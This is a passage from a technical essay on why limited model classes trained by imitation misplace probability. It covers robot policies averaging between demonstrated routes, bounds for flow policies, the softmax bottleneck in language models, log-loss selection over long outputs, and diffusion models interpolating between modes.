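The Jensen-Shannon result depends on ε. If ε were below 0.25, policy A would have the lower divergence. When Ke and colleagues varied ε, forward KL strongly favored M, reverse KL favored A except when ε was high, and Jensen-Shannon fell between the two. At ε = 0.5, M never picks c and matches the expert exactly.

The second test was a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the center. The expert took more than one route from start to finish, and random disturbances affected both the agent's choice of move and the move itself. Ke and colleagues calculated the exact divergence of every policy in the class from the expert. The policy with the lowest reverse KL kept to one mode, while the policies with the lowest forward KL and the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence interpolated between modes. When they replaced the exhaustive search with gradual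 training, the results had the same pattern on both problems.

The larger experiments by Ke and colleagues don't test the effect. They trained simulated robots, such as a walking humanoid, with reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon but not with forward KL. The demonstrations came from a program trained by reinforcement learning and had only one mode. Training tended to get stuck, so they mixed in some of the task's true reward with a weight of 0.2. Reverse KL reached higher rewards on three of the six robots and about the same on the others, which is little evidence of what either method does at a tree.

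### Policies that turn noise into actions

Robot engineers now have more flexible models than a single Gaussian. Diffusion and flow policies start from random Gaussian noise and turn it into an action in several steps. To train a flow policy, a program draws some noise u and a recorded action a, picks a random point on the straight line between them, and trains a network to predict the direction a − u from that point. At run time the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted directions until it arrives at an action. A diffusion policy learns to remove noise added to recorded actions. In principle, both can turn some noise samples into actions that go left of the tree and the rest into actions that go right.

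Suppose the policy is a map G that turns a single noise value u, drawn from the standard bell curve, into a position beside the tree. G sends low values of u to the left and high values to the right. Any position within a meter of the trunk is a crash, so the two safe regions are two meters apart. If G is continuous, some values of u must land in that gap and produce crashes.

The share of draws that land in the crossing depends on how steep G is. If the position changes by at most 20 meters per unit of u, the crossing takes up at least a tenth of a unit. In the middle of the bell curve, an interval that wide contains 4% of all draws. With a limit of 4 meters per unit, the share rises to 20%, and with a limit of 200 it falls to 0.4%. If the crossing were in the tail, between u = 2 and u = 2.1, it would contain only 0.5% of draws, but the car would then pass on the right in less than 2% of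 runs.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, prove general versions of this tradeoff for any number of modes and any number of noise dimensions. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two modes. Let L be the map's Lipschitz constant, which means that moving the noise by some distance moves the action by at most L times that distance. Let N be the number of modes to which the policy gives a probability above some threshold τ. Then

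N ≤ 1 + ⌊ 2(√(2π) |Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π) τ) × L/Δ ⌋

Here Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share τ of the probability below it, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The formula means that a smooth map can't give many widely separated modes a substantial probability each. But the limit is loose. For τ = 1%, the factor in front of L/Δ is about 545, so the formula allows up to 17 modes even for a very flat map with L = 0.03Δ.

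A second result concerns the bridge mass B, which here includes every action outside the modes:

B ≥ (N − 1) × φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)) × Δ / (2L)

where φ is the height of the bell curve. Doubling the steepness halves this minimum, and each additional mode raises it. If a policy gives 16 modes more than 1% each and keeps its bridge mass to 1%, L has to be at least 20 times Δ.

The proof starts from the fact that noise values leading to different modes must be at least Δ/L apart. It then uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives the least probability a region can gain when its boundary moves outward by a fixed distance. That minimum is the same in every dimension, so a policy cannot avoid the bridge by using more noise variables.

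These results hold whatever loss the engineer used, including the squared error on directions or denoised actions that diffusion and flow policies minimize. The forward KL argument doesn't carry over directly to those policies because they don't minimize the log loss. The bounds don't determine whether a policy that is too smooth will drop modes or keep them and produce actions between them.

Under either bound, a class of neural networks is limited only if something limits their steepness, L. A trained network's steepness is finite, but more training can increase it. Datres and colleagues warn that engineers often limit L themselves, since common ways of stabilizing training penalize steep maps.

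### Four navigation tasks

Datres and colleagues tested the tradeoff on four simulated tasks in which an agent moves across a square past obstacles. The Circle task has two routes around the obstacles, Sequential has four, and Radial and Corridor have 16 each. For each task, they trained a policy on 1,000 demonstrations. The policy saw one image of the starting position and output the whole path of 60 points at once, with no chance to correct it. A path succeeded if it hit no obstacle, ended near a valid endpoint and was not much shorter than the expert's paths.

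A regression policy failed every run on all four tasks because it output an average of the routes. The flow policy did much better, though the margin varied by task.

To measure its steepness, Datres and colleagues took pairs of noise values that led to different valid routes and decoded 101 evenly spaced points on the line between each pair. The bridge fraction in the table below is the share of these points that led to an invalid path. They also recorded how abruptly the path changed from one route to the other, as a multiple of the distance between routes. The fourth column gives the steepness that the second formula requires for a policy to represent all the routes at τ = 1% with a bridge mass of at most 1%.

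| Task | Routes | Measured L/Δ | Required L/Δ | Bridge fraction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | 1.3 | negligible | 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | 4.0 | negligible | 0.99 |
| Radial | 16 | 2.6 | 20 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.7 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

On the two hard tasks, the flow policy was far too smooth to separate the 16 routes cleanly. It still gave more than 1% of its probability to each of the 16 routes in Radial and to each of 15 in Corridor, but more than half of its paths were invalid. An appendix gives slightly different bridge fractions for the same policy, 0.53 and 0.59. Averaged over three training runs, its success rates were 94%, 91%, 49% and 44%, in the order of the table. The contrast between the easy and hard tasks is the same in both sets of figures.

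The bridge fraction differs from the policy's bridge mass because it is measured along lines between pairs of noise draws, and the policy almost never receives the noise on those lines. The noise for a path of 60 points has 120 coordinates, and in that many dimensions the midpoint between two random draws is only about 71% as far from the origin as a typical draw. The failure rate measures the policy's behavior more directly, but it also counts paths that touched a wall through ordinary imprecision. With the measured steepness, the formula requires a bridge mass of only about 8% in Radial and 11% in Corridor, much less than the observed failures. The measured steepness is a minimum, because the test may have missed a steeper crossing, and a steeper crossing would lower the required mass further. The experiment therefore links smooth maps to invalid paths but does not show that smoothness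 caused most of them.

No other policy in the comparison did much better. A diffusion policy succeeded in 44% of Radial runs and 41% of Corridor runs, and no policy exceeded 52% on either task.

### A training penalty that removes the modes

A policy can also lose the ability to separate modes because of a setting the engineer chose. In a conditional variational autoencoder, an encoder compresses the recorded action into a short code during training, and a decoder reconstructs the action from it. At run time there is no recorded action, so the policy draws a random code. To keep the training codes similar to the random ones, the loss includes a penalty, with weight β, on codes that carry information about the action.

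The code needs log K nats of information to distinguish K equally common modes, or 1.39 nats for four modes. If the penalty on that information is too strong, it outweighs the improvement in reconstruction, and the code ends up carrying no information. The decoder then has to output one path for all the routes, as regression does.

Datres and colleagues observed this change over a narrow range of β. In the Sequential task, the policy succeeded in 94% of runs at β = 0.01, in 73% at 0.02 and in none at 0.04 or above. In Circle, success fell from 90% at β = 0.1 to 17% at 0.31 and to zero at 0.62. The network's size did not change, so the penalty alone made it behave like a much more limited model. ACT, a robot policy of this type, has a default β of 10, which Datres and colleagues expect to produce policies with a single mode. They did not test this on ACT, and the critical value of β differs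 between tasks.

### How many modes robot demonstrations have

In all of these tests, the experimenters designed the demonstrations to have several modes. Datres and colleagues also asked how common such demonstrations are in the benchmarks for comparing robot policies. Their estimator takes a recorded situation, finds similar ones in other demonstrations, and fits a mixture of Gaussians to those situations and the actions that followed. It then counts the peaks in the predicted actions, ignoring any with less than 2.5% of the probability. On the four navigation tasks it gave 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92 modes, very close to the true numbers.

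On the standard benchmarks, the average was barely above one. The table gives the estimates for the next 10 and 30 actions, along with the scores of regression and the flow policy at the end of training. The last row is the paper's own task on a real surgical robot.

| Benchmark | Modes (10 / 30 actions) | Regression | Flow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, pushing a T-shaped block | 1.07 / 1.01 | 0.72 of 1 | 0.83 of 1 |
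| BlockPush, pushing two blocks to targets | 1.14 / 1.16 | 1.99 of 2 | 0.47 of 2 |
| Kitchen, a series of kitchen tasks | 1.14 / 1.23 | 2.76 of 4 | 2.53 of 4 |
| LIBERO, following spoken-style instructions | 1.01 / 1.03 | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| Meta-World, 50 arm tasks | 1.04 / 1.07 | 57.7% | 34.1% |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 / 2.27 | 0% | 95% |

Regression outperformed the flow policy on four of the five simulated benchmarks, but some of the other flexible policies beat regression. The best policy on Meta-World, for instance, reached 73.5%. When working from camera images in the Kitchen task, regression completed an average of 0.53 of the four goals, against 2.33 for the flow policy.

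If the data have only one mode, any advantage of generative policies over regression needs another explanation. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) looked for one by adding and removing components of generative policies on 28 common benchmarks, with inputs ranging from joint positions to camera images and language. The most important factor was the combination of adding random noise during training and building the action in several steps, each with its own training target. Both features can help even when the data have only one mode. Pan and colleagues present this as correcting popular misconceptions about why generative policies outperform regression.

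However, a low average doesn't rule out modes that matter. An average of 1.07 could mean that 7% of situations have two modes and the rest have one, and a driver who meets a tree on 7% of the route still has to get around it. Datres and colleagues themselves suggest the choices may be concentrated at starting points or forks. The cutoff also hides rare modes, which a dataset of a few hundred demonstrations would capture least well.

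### Grasping tissue on either side of a tumor

Datres and colleagues studied a real case with two modes, using the surgical robot and a model of the human abdomen. The robot had to grasp a piece of bowel without touching a marked area, which stood for something like a tumor. There was a safe place to grasp on each side of it. They recorded 90 demonstrations, 45 for each side, and tested every policy 20 times.

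The regression policy grasped the forbidden area in all 20 runs, the same failure that Ke and colleagues describe for the tree, but on a physical robot. The flow policy used both sides equally often and succeeded 19 times, grasping the forbidden area once. Another policy, a type of autoencoder, had collapsed to one side during training and never used the other, but it still succeeded in 17 of 20 runs.

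That result supports Ke and colleagues' argument for copying one mode, since a policy that ignores half of what the surgeon does can still do the job safely. But it doesn't show that copying one mode is better than copying both. The flow policy did at least as well, and the difference between 17 and 19 successes is too small to matter with so few runs. The collapse was also an accident of training, not a result of reverse KL.

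The more flexible policies still made mistakes that were absent from the demonstrations. Across all five, 8 of 100 runs ended with a grasp in the forbidden area, including 2 from the policy with one mode. One policy had no such grasps in 20 runs, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Tests of this size can detect a policy that puts half of its probability on the forbidden area, but not one that puts 1% there.

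### When demonstrations have several modes

Regression averages different strategies only when the demonstrations use them in situations that look the same to the policy. In BlockPush, the demonstrations push the blocks to their targets in different orders. The regression policy, which always outputs the same action for the same input, still completed 1.99 of 2 goals on average. The order in which it pushed the blocks also varied between runs almost as much as a coin toss would, with an entropy of 0.98 bits. This is probably because the blocks started in different places each time and their positions largely determined the order, so regression could copy the variety.

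Demonstrated actions still have several modes when the situation allows more than one way to act. A robot arm can often reach the same point with its elbow up or down, and an average of the two sets of joint angles may not reach the point. People also differ in style, and they may act on memory or on information that the policy lacks. Giving the policy better sensors or a longer memory can therefore reduce the number of modes even if the demonstrator behaves the same way.

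The number of modes also depends on how far ahead a policy plans. For the tissue task, the estimate rose from 1.47 modes for the next 10 actions to 2.27 for the next 30, because the first small movements toward either side look alike. Policies that plan only a few actions before observing again have an advantage. Once a small error has moved the car slightly left, the policy can follow the drivers recorded in that position, who mostly continued left.

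Finally, demonstrations with several modes cause no problem if the actions between the modes are acceptable. Drivers on an empty road may keep slightly to the left or slightly to the right, and a policy that averages the two drives down the middle, which is harmless even if no driver did exactly that. The tree and tumor examples differ because the demonstrators avoided the middle for a reason.

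## Limited models of text

At each step, a language model gives a separate probability to every token in its vocabulary. It could give about half to "left", about half to "right" and almost none to "straight", so it doesn't have to average its options the way a regression policy does. It still has limits, and the easiest to analyze is in the output layer, the last step of the computation.

### Scoring many tokens from a short vector

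A language model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of d numbers that stays the same in every context. To score a token, the output layer multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the products. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The smallest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a d of 768, so it sets the probabilities of all those tokens by adjusting only 768 numbers in each context.

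The paper *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named this limit. The true log probabilities form a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. The table's rank is the smallest number of columns from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. A model's table has a rank of at most d + 1. If the true table has a higher rank, the model gets the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however good the rest of the network is. The paper hypothesizes that the true table for natural language has a high rank.

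Take the smallest case, d = 1. Suppose the tokens "iced", "lukewarm" and "hot" have the vectors −1, 0 and 1, and people say they take their tea iced or hot equally often but never lukewarm. The scores are −h, 0 and h, so the probability of "iced" times that of "hot" always equals the square of the probability of "lukewarm". Log loss is lowest at h = 0, where each word gets one third. The model can't make both "iced" and "hot" likely without making "lukewarm" likely too, much as the single Gaussian couldn't avoid the plate. With d = 2, "lukewarm" could have a vector off the line between the other two, and the problem would disappear.

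### "King or woman"

Realistic models have hundreds of dimensions, but their token vectors still fall into patterns. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, use a sentence about a jester who debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first and then decides on one of them. The next word should be "king" or "woman". The vectors for king, queen, man and woman tend to form a parallelogram, because the difference between king and queen resembles the difference between man and woman. In an exact parallelogram,

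king + woman = queen + man

The scores of the four words then satisfy the same equation in every context. Softmax turns sums of scores into products of probabilities, so

P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man)

If people choose "king" and "woman" half the time each, log loss is lowest when each of the four words has a probability of 25%. Half of the model's answers would then be "queen" or "man", which the sentence rules out. The result is the same as for an office with two kinds of letter. The model in effect picks the person's rank and sex independently, so it can't produce "king" and "woman" without also producing "queen" and "man". Increasing d doesn't help as long as the four vectors keep this relation.

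Real parallelograms are only approximate. Chang and McCallum prove that a near-parallelogram has nearly the same effect. In their example, the two sides of the vector equation differ by a vector of length 0.01, and h has a length of at most 20. The two sums of scores can then differ by at most 0.2, and the leak to "queen" and "man" is at least 47.5%. If the two sides differed by 0.46 in the most helpful direction, the same h could reduce the leak to 1%. How much the limit matters depends on how exact the parallelogram is, and on whether training finds the right h without making the probabilities of other words less accurate.

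In the illustration of the jester sentence, GPT-2 gives "king" 70%, "queen" 15%, "woman" 5% and "man" 2%. The product of the probabilities of "king" and "woman" is about 12 times the product for "queen" and "man", so this parallelogram is far from exact. The model could have given "woman" more probability than it did.

Chang and McCallum also tested the effect with sentences built from templates. Each sentence named two of the four words in an analogy and ended where one of them should follow. They fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on these sentences with its token vectors frozen, and compared it with a version that mixes the outputs of three softmaxes, each with its own hidden vector. When the two words were at opposite corners of the parallelogram, like king and woman, the ordinary layer's log loss was 0.27 nats higher than the mixture's. As the geometry predicts, the gap was smaller, at 0.12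 nats, for neighbors like king and queen, which a single vector can favor together.

A limited output layer doesn't always put much probability on wrong words. In one test sentence, the next word should be either "Paris" or "Germany". The ordinary model gave "Paris" 89%, "France" 4.5% and "Germany" 3.3%. Chang and McCallum's improved layer, which combines several hidden vectors, lowered "Paris" to 54% and raised "Germany" to 39%, but it also raised "France", which wasn't one of the choices, to 6.4%. In ordinary web text, the improved layer lowered the small GPT-2's log loss by only 0.023 nats per token, though the gain was three to five times larger in the most ambiguous contexts.

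### Low-rank errors and their repair

Sampling programs often discard the least probable tokens before they draw one. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, offer an explanation of why this works. They start from how far a model can underrate a token. Suppose that in some context the model's log probability for every token is at most δ below the true one. Every token then has at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. Because the probabilities sum to one, little is left over for any single token to gain:

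Q(token) ≤ P(token) + 1 − e^(−δ)

A token that people never use in that context therefore gets a probability of at most 1 − e^(−δ). A program that discards every token with a probability at or below this bound produces only tokens that people do use there. For δ = 0.05, the bound is about 4.9%.

The guarantee depends heavily on the token whose probability the model gets most wrong. If the model gives one rare word a hundredth of its true probability, δ is 4.6 and the threshold rises to 99%, so the program would discard almost everything. Finlayson and colleagues prove that a safe threshold exists, but they don't show that the thresholds people use are high enough. A threshold also discards rare words that people do use.

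They therefore also propose a repair that uses the geometry of the output layer. When h minimizes the log loss for a context, the average token vector under the model equals the average under the true distribution. The Gaussian fitted to the cups also had the right mean, although no one puts a cup there. In the jester sentence, the average of the vectors for "king" and "woman" is also the average for "queen" and "man", so the output layer can't distinguish the two pairs. But a program can calculate which true distributions would have led to the observed output. If all of them give a token some probability, people must sometimes use that token in that context.

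In one example, three tokens have one-number vectors of 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, and the model gives them probabilities of 33%, 50% and 17%. If no token's true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's figure, the true distribution could be 0%, 70% and 30%, which has the same average vector. The model may therefore be wrong to give the first token any probability. No distribution that gives the second or third token 0% can match the average vector within the 1.9 limit. The method keeps the 17% token and rejects the 33% one, which no probability threshold can do.

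Finlayson and colleagues tested a faster, approximate version of this method by having four sizes of GPT-2 continue 5,000 passages of web text. With restrictive sampling, it raised a score for similarity to human text by about two to three points out of 100 at every size. With less restrictive settings, no method consistently scored best. They suggest that low-rank errors attracted little attention because people almost always discard the least probable tokens. The small gains support the view that the output layer causes some errors, but don't show that it causes most of them.

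### Words that can never rank first

In the tea example, "lukewarm" can never be the single most probable word, because "iced" or "hot" scores at least as high. In more dimensions, the same is true of any token whose vector lies inside the shape that the other vectors enclose, unless the layer also adds a separate fixed amount to each token's score. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched for such tokens in 150 published models. For each token, their method either finds an h that ranks it first or proves that none exists.

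None of the 7 language models had such a token, but 13 of the 143 translation models did, all from a single family. Nearly all of these tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were word stems. Grivas and colleagues conclude that most practitioners don't need to worry about them.

*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the most probable token its correct probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. For example, token vectors can sit around a circle, so that the hidden state h can point toward any one of them. But "king" and "woman" may each be able to rank first without being able to take the top two places together. Grivas and colleagues show that the bottleneck rarely excludes a word completely, but their results leave open how well a model can represent a choice among several words. These results therefore don't contradict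 Chang and McCallum's. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the limited output layer as a partial restriction in practice.

### How much the output layer explains

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with the Pile, the text they were all trained on. For each sampled context, Izzo counted which tokens followed it anywhere in the corpus and compared their shares with the model's probabilities. Izzo measured the difference as total variation, the fraction of the probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. It was at most 0.0056 for 20% of the contexts but large for many others.

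Izzo tested whether the output layer was responsible by fitting a table with the same rank limit directly to about 84,000 contexts. The table had a width of 2,560, the same as the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and no other restriction. It matched the text far better than even the largest trained model, so the output layer could have represented these distributions, and something else in the models or their training limited the fit.

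Izzo warns that a fit to 84,000 contexts may not extend to all of the roughly 300 billion predictions that training covers. Half of the sampled contexts were also easy for a narrow output layer to fit, because their entropy was below 0.24 nats and one continuation dominated.

The worst matches were mostly for contexts that occur only a few times in the corpus, and Izzo attributes much of that mismatch to counts too small to show the true distribution. Frequent contexts don't have this problem, but they matched worse when their continuations were less predictable. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the correlation between the entropy of the text and the mismatch was 0.81 for the 12-billion-parameter model. The tag "<type>" occurred 18,562 times. What followed it was about as unpredictable as a choice among 47 equally likely tokens, but the model's distribution was as spread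 out as a choice among 970. One would expect this of a limited model that covers every option. But Izzo notes that very short contexts contribute little to the training loss, so training may have done little to improve the model's predictions for them. The comparison doesn't show how much of the mismatch comes from this and how much from limited capacity.

### Poor model classes and facts seen once

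A model can also fail because it can't compute the right answer from the text it receives. Kalai and colleagues have a theorem for this case, which converts generating an answer into judging one. Suppose each question has one right answer and there are C possible answers. A judge sees a question with the right answer half the time and with a random wrong answer otherwise. The judge calls the answer valid if the model gives it more than some threshold probability. Let opt be the lowest error rate that any model in the class can achieve this way, with any threshold. Then every model in the class answers wrongly with probability at least

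2 (1 − 1/C) × opt

The trigram model that confuses "her mind" and "his mind" gives "her mind" the same probability after both openings, so the judge returns the same verdict whether that answer is right or wrong. The judge is therefore wrong half the time, which makes opt ½. With C = 2, the theorem gives an error rate of at least ½.

The bound holds for every model in the class, so a different training objective doesn't help. Reverse KL made the cup-setter safe by restricting it to one side of the plate, but a trigram model that always wrote "her mind" would still be wrong about every man, which is half of the cases. It could do better only by declining to answer, which this theorem doesn't allow.

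Kalai and colleagues also attribute a letter-counting failure to a poor model. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 language model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in each of ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word first and counts correctly. They assume that the two models had similar training data and conclude that the difference comes from the model.

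Their result on birthdays and other facts that appear only once in the training data is separate, because it concerns finite data and holds for any model class. It gives a lower bound on the error rate that is useful only for large samples, since it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the share of training examples with such facts, where N is the number of training examples. If that share is 20% and the model is well calibrated, the error rate is at least about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

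### Small leaks in long outputs

These errors concern a single token or a short answer. Language models write long texts, where small errors have many chances to occur. Suppose that at every step a model has a probability of 0.0001 of choosing a token no person would write there. The share of 500-token outputs with at least one such token is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ = 4.9%

For 5,000 tokens the share is 39%. Log loss barely registers the leak, which costs 0.0001 nats per token.

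The forward KL per token is a poor guide to the leak in a long output. An average of 0.01 nats is consistent with any leak from zero to 99.3% over 500 tokens. For example, if people choose between two acceptable words equally often at every step and the model chooses them 57% and 43% of the time, its forward KL is about 0.01 nats per token, but it never writes anything a person wouldn't.

Real models can have a much higher KL. In Chang and McCallum's tests on web text, GPT-2 small's log loss was 0.16 nats per token higher than GPT-2 medium's. Since GPT-2 medium's KL can't be negative, GPT-2 small's must be at least 0.16 nats per token, or 82 nats over 500 tokens. The general bound is useless at that level, so the leak has to be estimated from the model's outputs.

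### When log loss selects the wrong model

Rohatgi and colleagues study a different question about length: whether log loss selects a good model when the class contains one but doesn't contain the demonstrator. They measure error with the squared Hellinger distance between the model's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole outputs, which is 0 when the distributions are equal and 2 when they share no possible outputs. If every output is rated between 0 and 1 for quality, the model's average rating is below the demonstrator's by at most the unsquared Hellinger distance.

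When the class contains the demonstrator, the guarantee for log loss doesn't weaken as the horizon H grows. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in some classes without the demonstrator, the best model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² from the demonstrator, but log loss selects a model whose squared distance is of the order of ε²H, until it reaches a constant. This happens even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

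An invented example shows how. In an archive of letters, one in 1,000 is in Welsh and the rest are in English. The class contains only two models, both of which choose the language with the right frequency:

- Model A writes English exactly as people do, but gives each correct Welsh token only a twentieth of its true probability.
- Model B writes both languages almost correctly, but at each step has a 0.2% chance of choosing a token that no person would write.

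| Tokens per letter | Forward KL, A | Forward KL, B | Squared Hellinger, A | Squared Hellinger, B | Letters with an undemonstrated token, A | Letters with an undemonstrated token, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.002 | 1.26 | 0.1% | 86% |

B has the lower log loss at every length. A fails on only one letter in 1,000, but each failure adds about 3 nats of loss per token, so the total grows with the length of the letter. B's errors are spread over all letters and add little loss. A person who wanted letters like those in the archive would choose A, because only its Welsh letters are bad and those are rare.

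The size of the problem depends on W, the largest factor by which any model in the class underestimates the probability of a demonstrated step. Here W is 20. Rohatgi and colleagues show that log loss selects a model whose squared Hellinger distance is at most on the order of H log W times the smallest in the class, apart from a term that shrinks with more data and a factor that depends on how certain the guarantee has to be. If W is unbounded, the multiplier can be infinite, because log loss can rule out the good model for giving zero probability to a single kind of demonstrated behavior.

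### Remedies that are possible but hard to compute

The recordings do contain enough information to avoid the growth with the horizon. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt the ρ-estimator, a method from statistics that compares candidate models in pairs. It replaces the logarithm with a function that stays between −1 and 1, so no recording can count for more than 1. In the archive with 1,000-token letters, one Welsh letter counts about 3,000 nats against model A under log loss. Under the ρ-estimator it counts at most 1, so the English letters outweigh it and the estimator selects A. At any horizon, the selected model's error is at most a constant times the lowest error in the class, plus the usual term for limited data.

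The method is impractical for a large class, because it has to search for the model that does best against its strongest rival and multiply probability ratios over all H steps. But it works for a short list of models, so an engineer can train several candidates with log loss on separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator to choose among them. This protects against an unlucky sample, but the factor of H remains.

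Another change removes the dependence on W by mixing a little of the demonstrator's own probability into the model's during training. That requires knowing the probability the demonstrator gave to each recorded step. A large model that teaches a smaller one can supply these numbers, but recordings of people don't contain them.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that trains on a sum of separate losses for each step can avoid multiplying the best model's error by a factor of order H in the worst case. They point out that the best model's error in their example is only about 2^(−H), so even H times that error is tiny for long outputs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a practical language model has a large error for this reason.

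They also ask whether a different algorithm could do better in reasonable time. They study a simplified language model with fixed features, where only the output layer's weights are learned. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for this model can achieve a constant factor, or even one that grows as slowly as e^((log H)^(1−c)) for some constant c > 0. The result doesn't rule out a factor such as √H. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they give an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor to about H/K for any fixed K, with a running time that increases with K.

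## What kinds of behavior receive the misplaced probability

A neural network represents its input internally as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and computes its output from them. Inputs with similar representations usually lead to similar outputs. Training that makes a demonstrated behavior more probable therefore tends to do the same for anything the network represents in nearly the same way. Probability leaked from "king" and "woman" to "queen" and "man" because the vectors of the four words are related. A word with an unrelated vector, such as "carburetor", would have gained almost no probability.

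Misplaced probability therefore goes mostly to behavior close to what people have shown. Examples include the robot paths that ran between two valid routes and the false birthdays that Kalai and colleagues analyzed, which were wrong but still dates. The behavior is close in the network's representation, so a person may not see the resemblance.

### Averages between modes

Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in small steps, much as diffusion policies do with a robot's actions. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) first trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.05, and drew 100 million samples. A model that matched this distribution perfectly would produce about 0.2 samples on average that were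 more than six standard deviations from every cluster's center. The trained model produced samples in the gaps between neighboring clusters, and fewer of them appeared farther from the clusters.

More training data, more denoising steps and a wider gap all made these samples less common. When Aithal and colleagues moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed between it and the cluster at 2. By contrast, samples from the single Gaussian fitted to the cups got worse as the modes moved apart. The two models probably differ because a diffusion model settles on a mode gradually. A sample ends up in a gap only if it is still between clusters in the last steps, when little noise remains, and few samples are still there if the clusters are far apart.

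For data this simple, a formula gives the exact function the network has to learn. The exact function jumps from one cluster to the next, but the network learned a smoothed version, particularly for the last 20 of the 1,000 steps. When Aithal and colleagues ran the same sampling procedure with the exact function, no samples landed in the gaps. The error is therefore in the learned function, which fits the proof by Datres and colleagues that a smooth map can't separate modes cleanly. It is unclear how much of the smoothing comes from limited capacity, because more data also reduced the stray samples.

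Aithal and colleagues found samples only between clusters that were close together. With 25 clusters in a square grid, samples appeared between adjacent clusters. When they rotated the grid by 45 degrees, clusters on the same horizontal line were diagonal neighbors, about 41% farther apart than adjacent ones, and no samples appeared between them.

It is harder to tell which outputs are neighbors when the outputs are pictures. Aithal and colleagues trained a network on small black-and-white images with three columns. A triangle could appear only in the first column, a square only in the second and a pentagon only in the third, each half of the time. No training image had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated images did. Some had one square above another, for example. Averaging the pixels of an image with a high square and an image with a low square would give two gray squares,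 but the network drew two solid ones.

Aithal and colleagues mapped the activity of the network's narrowest layer in two dimensions. The images with two squares lay between those with a high square and those with a low one, so they conclude that the blending happens in the representation. Such maps distort distances, so the evidence is only suggestive. The network would also produce these images if it drew each part of the picture independently of the rest, like the model that picks a letter's opening and closing separately.

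They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. It generated sharp images of hands, some with missing fingers and some with six to eight. Of 130 images that they labeled manually, 88 had five fingers and 40 had too many or too few. They propose that blending between modes causes these errors. This explanation is less certain here than for the clusters of numbers, because no formula gives the exact function for photographs, and without it they couldn't repeat the test that removed the stray samples.

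If a model then trains on its own output, its near misses become examples to imitate. In a series of models, each trained only on images from the previous one, the share of images with repeated shapes grew exponentially. With the grid of 25 clusters, the clusters had almost merged into one by the twentieth model.

### One tool's name with another's arguments

In the office example, the limited model combined the opening of one kind of letter with the closing of another. In *MAD-OPD*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about language models that use software tools. They study distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to copy larger "teacher" models. The student writes text, and the training loss compares its probabilities for each token with the teachers'. They argue that forward KL makes the student cover every strategy the teachers might use, and that sampling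 one token at a time then combines parts of incompatible strategies, such as one tool's name and another tool's arguments.

Suppose a teacher handles a request in two ways, equally often. It either calls a calendar tool with a date or an email tool with an address. Under the chain rule, a model that matches the teacher's next-token probabilities exactly would call the calendar with an address with probability

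P(calendar) × P(address after calendar) = ½ × 0 = 0

The student covers both strategies, but it chooses between them only once, when it writes the tool's name, because the probabilities of later tokens depend on that name. Wang and colleagues state in their proof about code generation that at the forward KL optimum, every token has exactly the teacher's probability. The student would then mix strategies only as often as the teacher does, so forward KL alone can't cause the mixing they describe.

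A limited student could still mix strategies if it couldn't use the tool's name when choosing the arguments, just as the trigram model couldn't use "She" when choosing a pronoun. A modern language model is unlikely to have this problem, because the name appears only a few tokens before the arguments. It is more likely to lose track of a choice that it made many pages earlier or that it can recognize only by combining many clues.

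Wang and colleagues' training method may be another cause. Two teachers debate what to do, then score the student's text with the transcript of the debate in view, but the student never sees the transcript. The debate is about the situation rather than the student's draft, so the transcript may recommend the email tool when the student has already written "calendar". Suppose half of the transcripts recommend email and half recommend calendar, and a teacher whose transcript recommends email writes an address after "calendar" with probability r. Under forward KL, the best student then writes an address after "calendar" with probability r/2. If r is 20%, one calendar call in ten is mismatched.

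A sensible teacher would respond to the word "calendar" by supplying a date, so r may be close to zero. Recordings of people don't have this problem, because the person who named the tool also wrote the arguments, with the same plan in mind. If the mixing does occur, it would result from this form of distillation, and would not show that copying recordings by forward KL produces mixed strategies.

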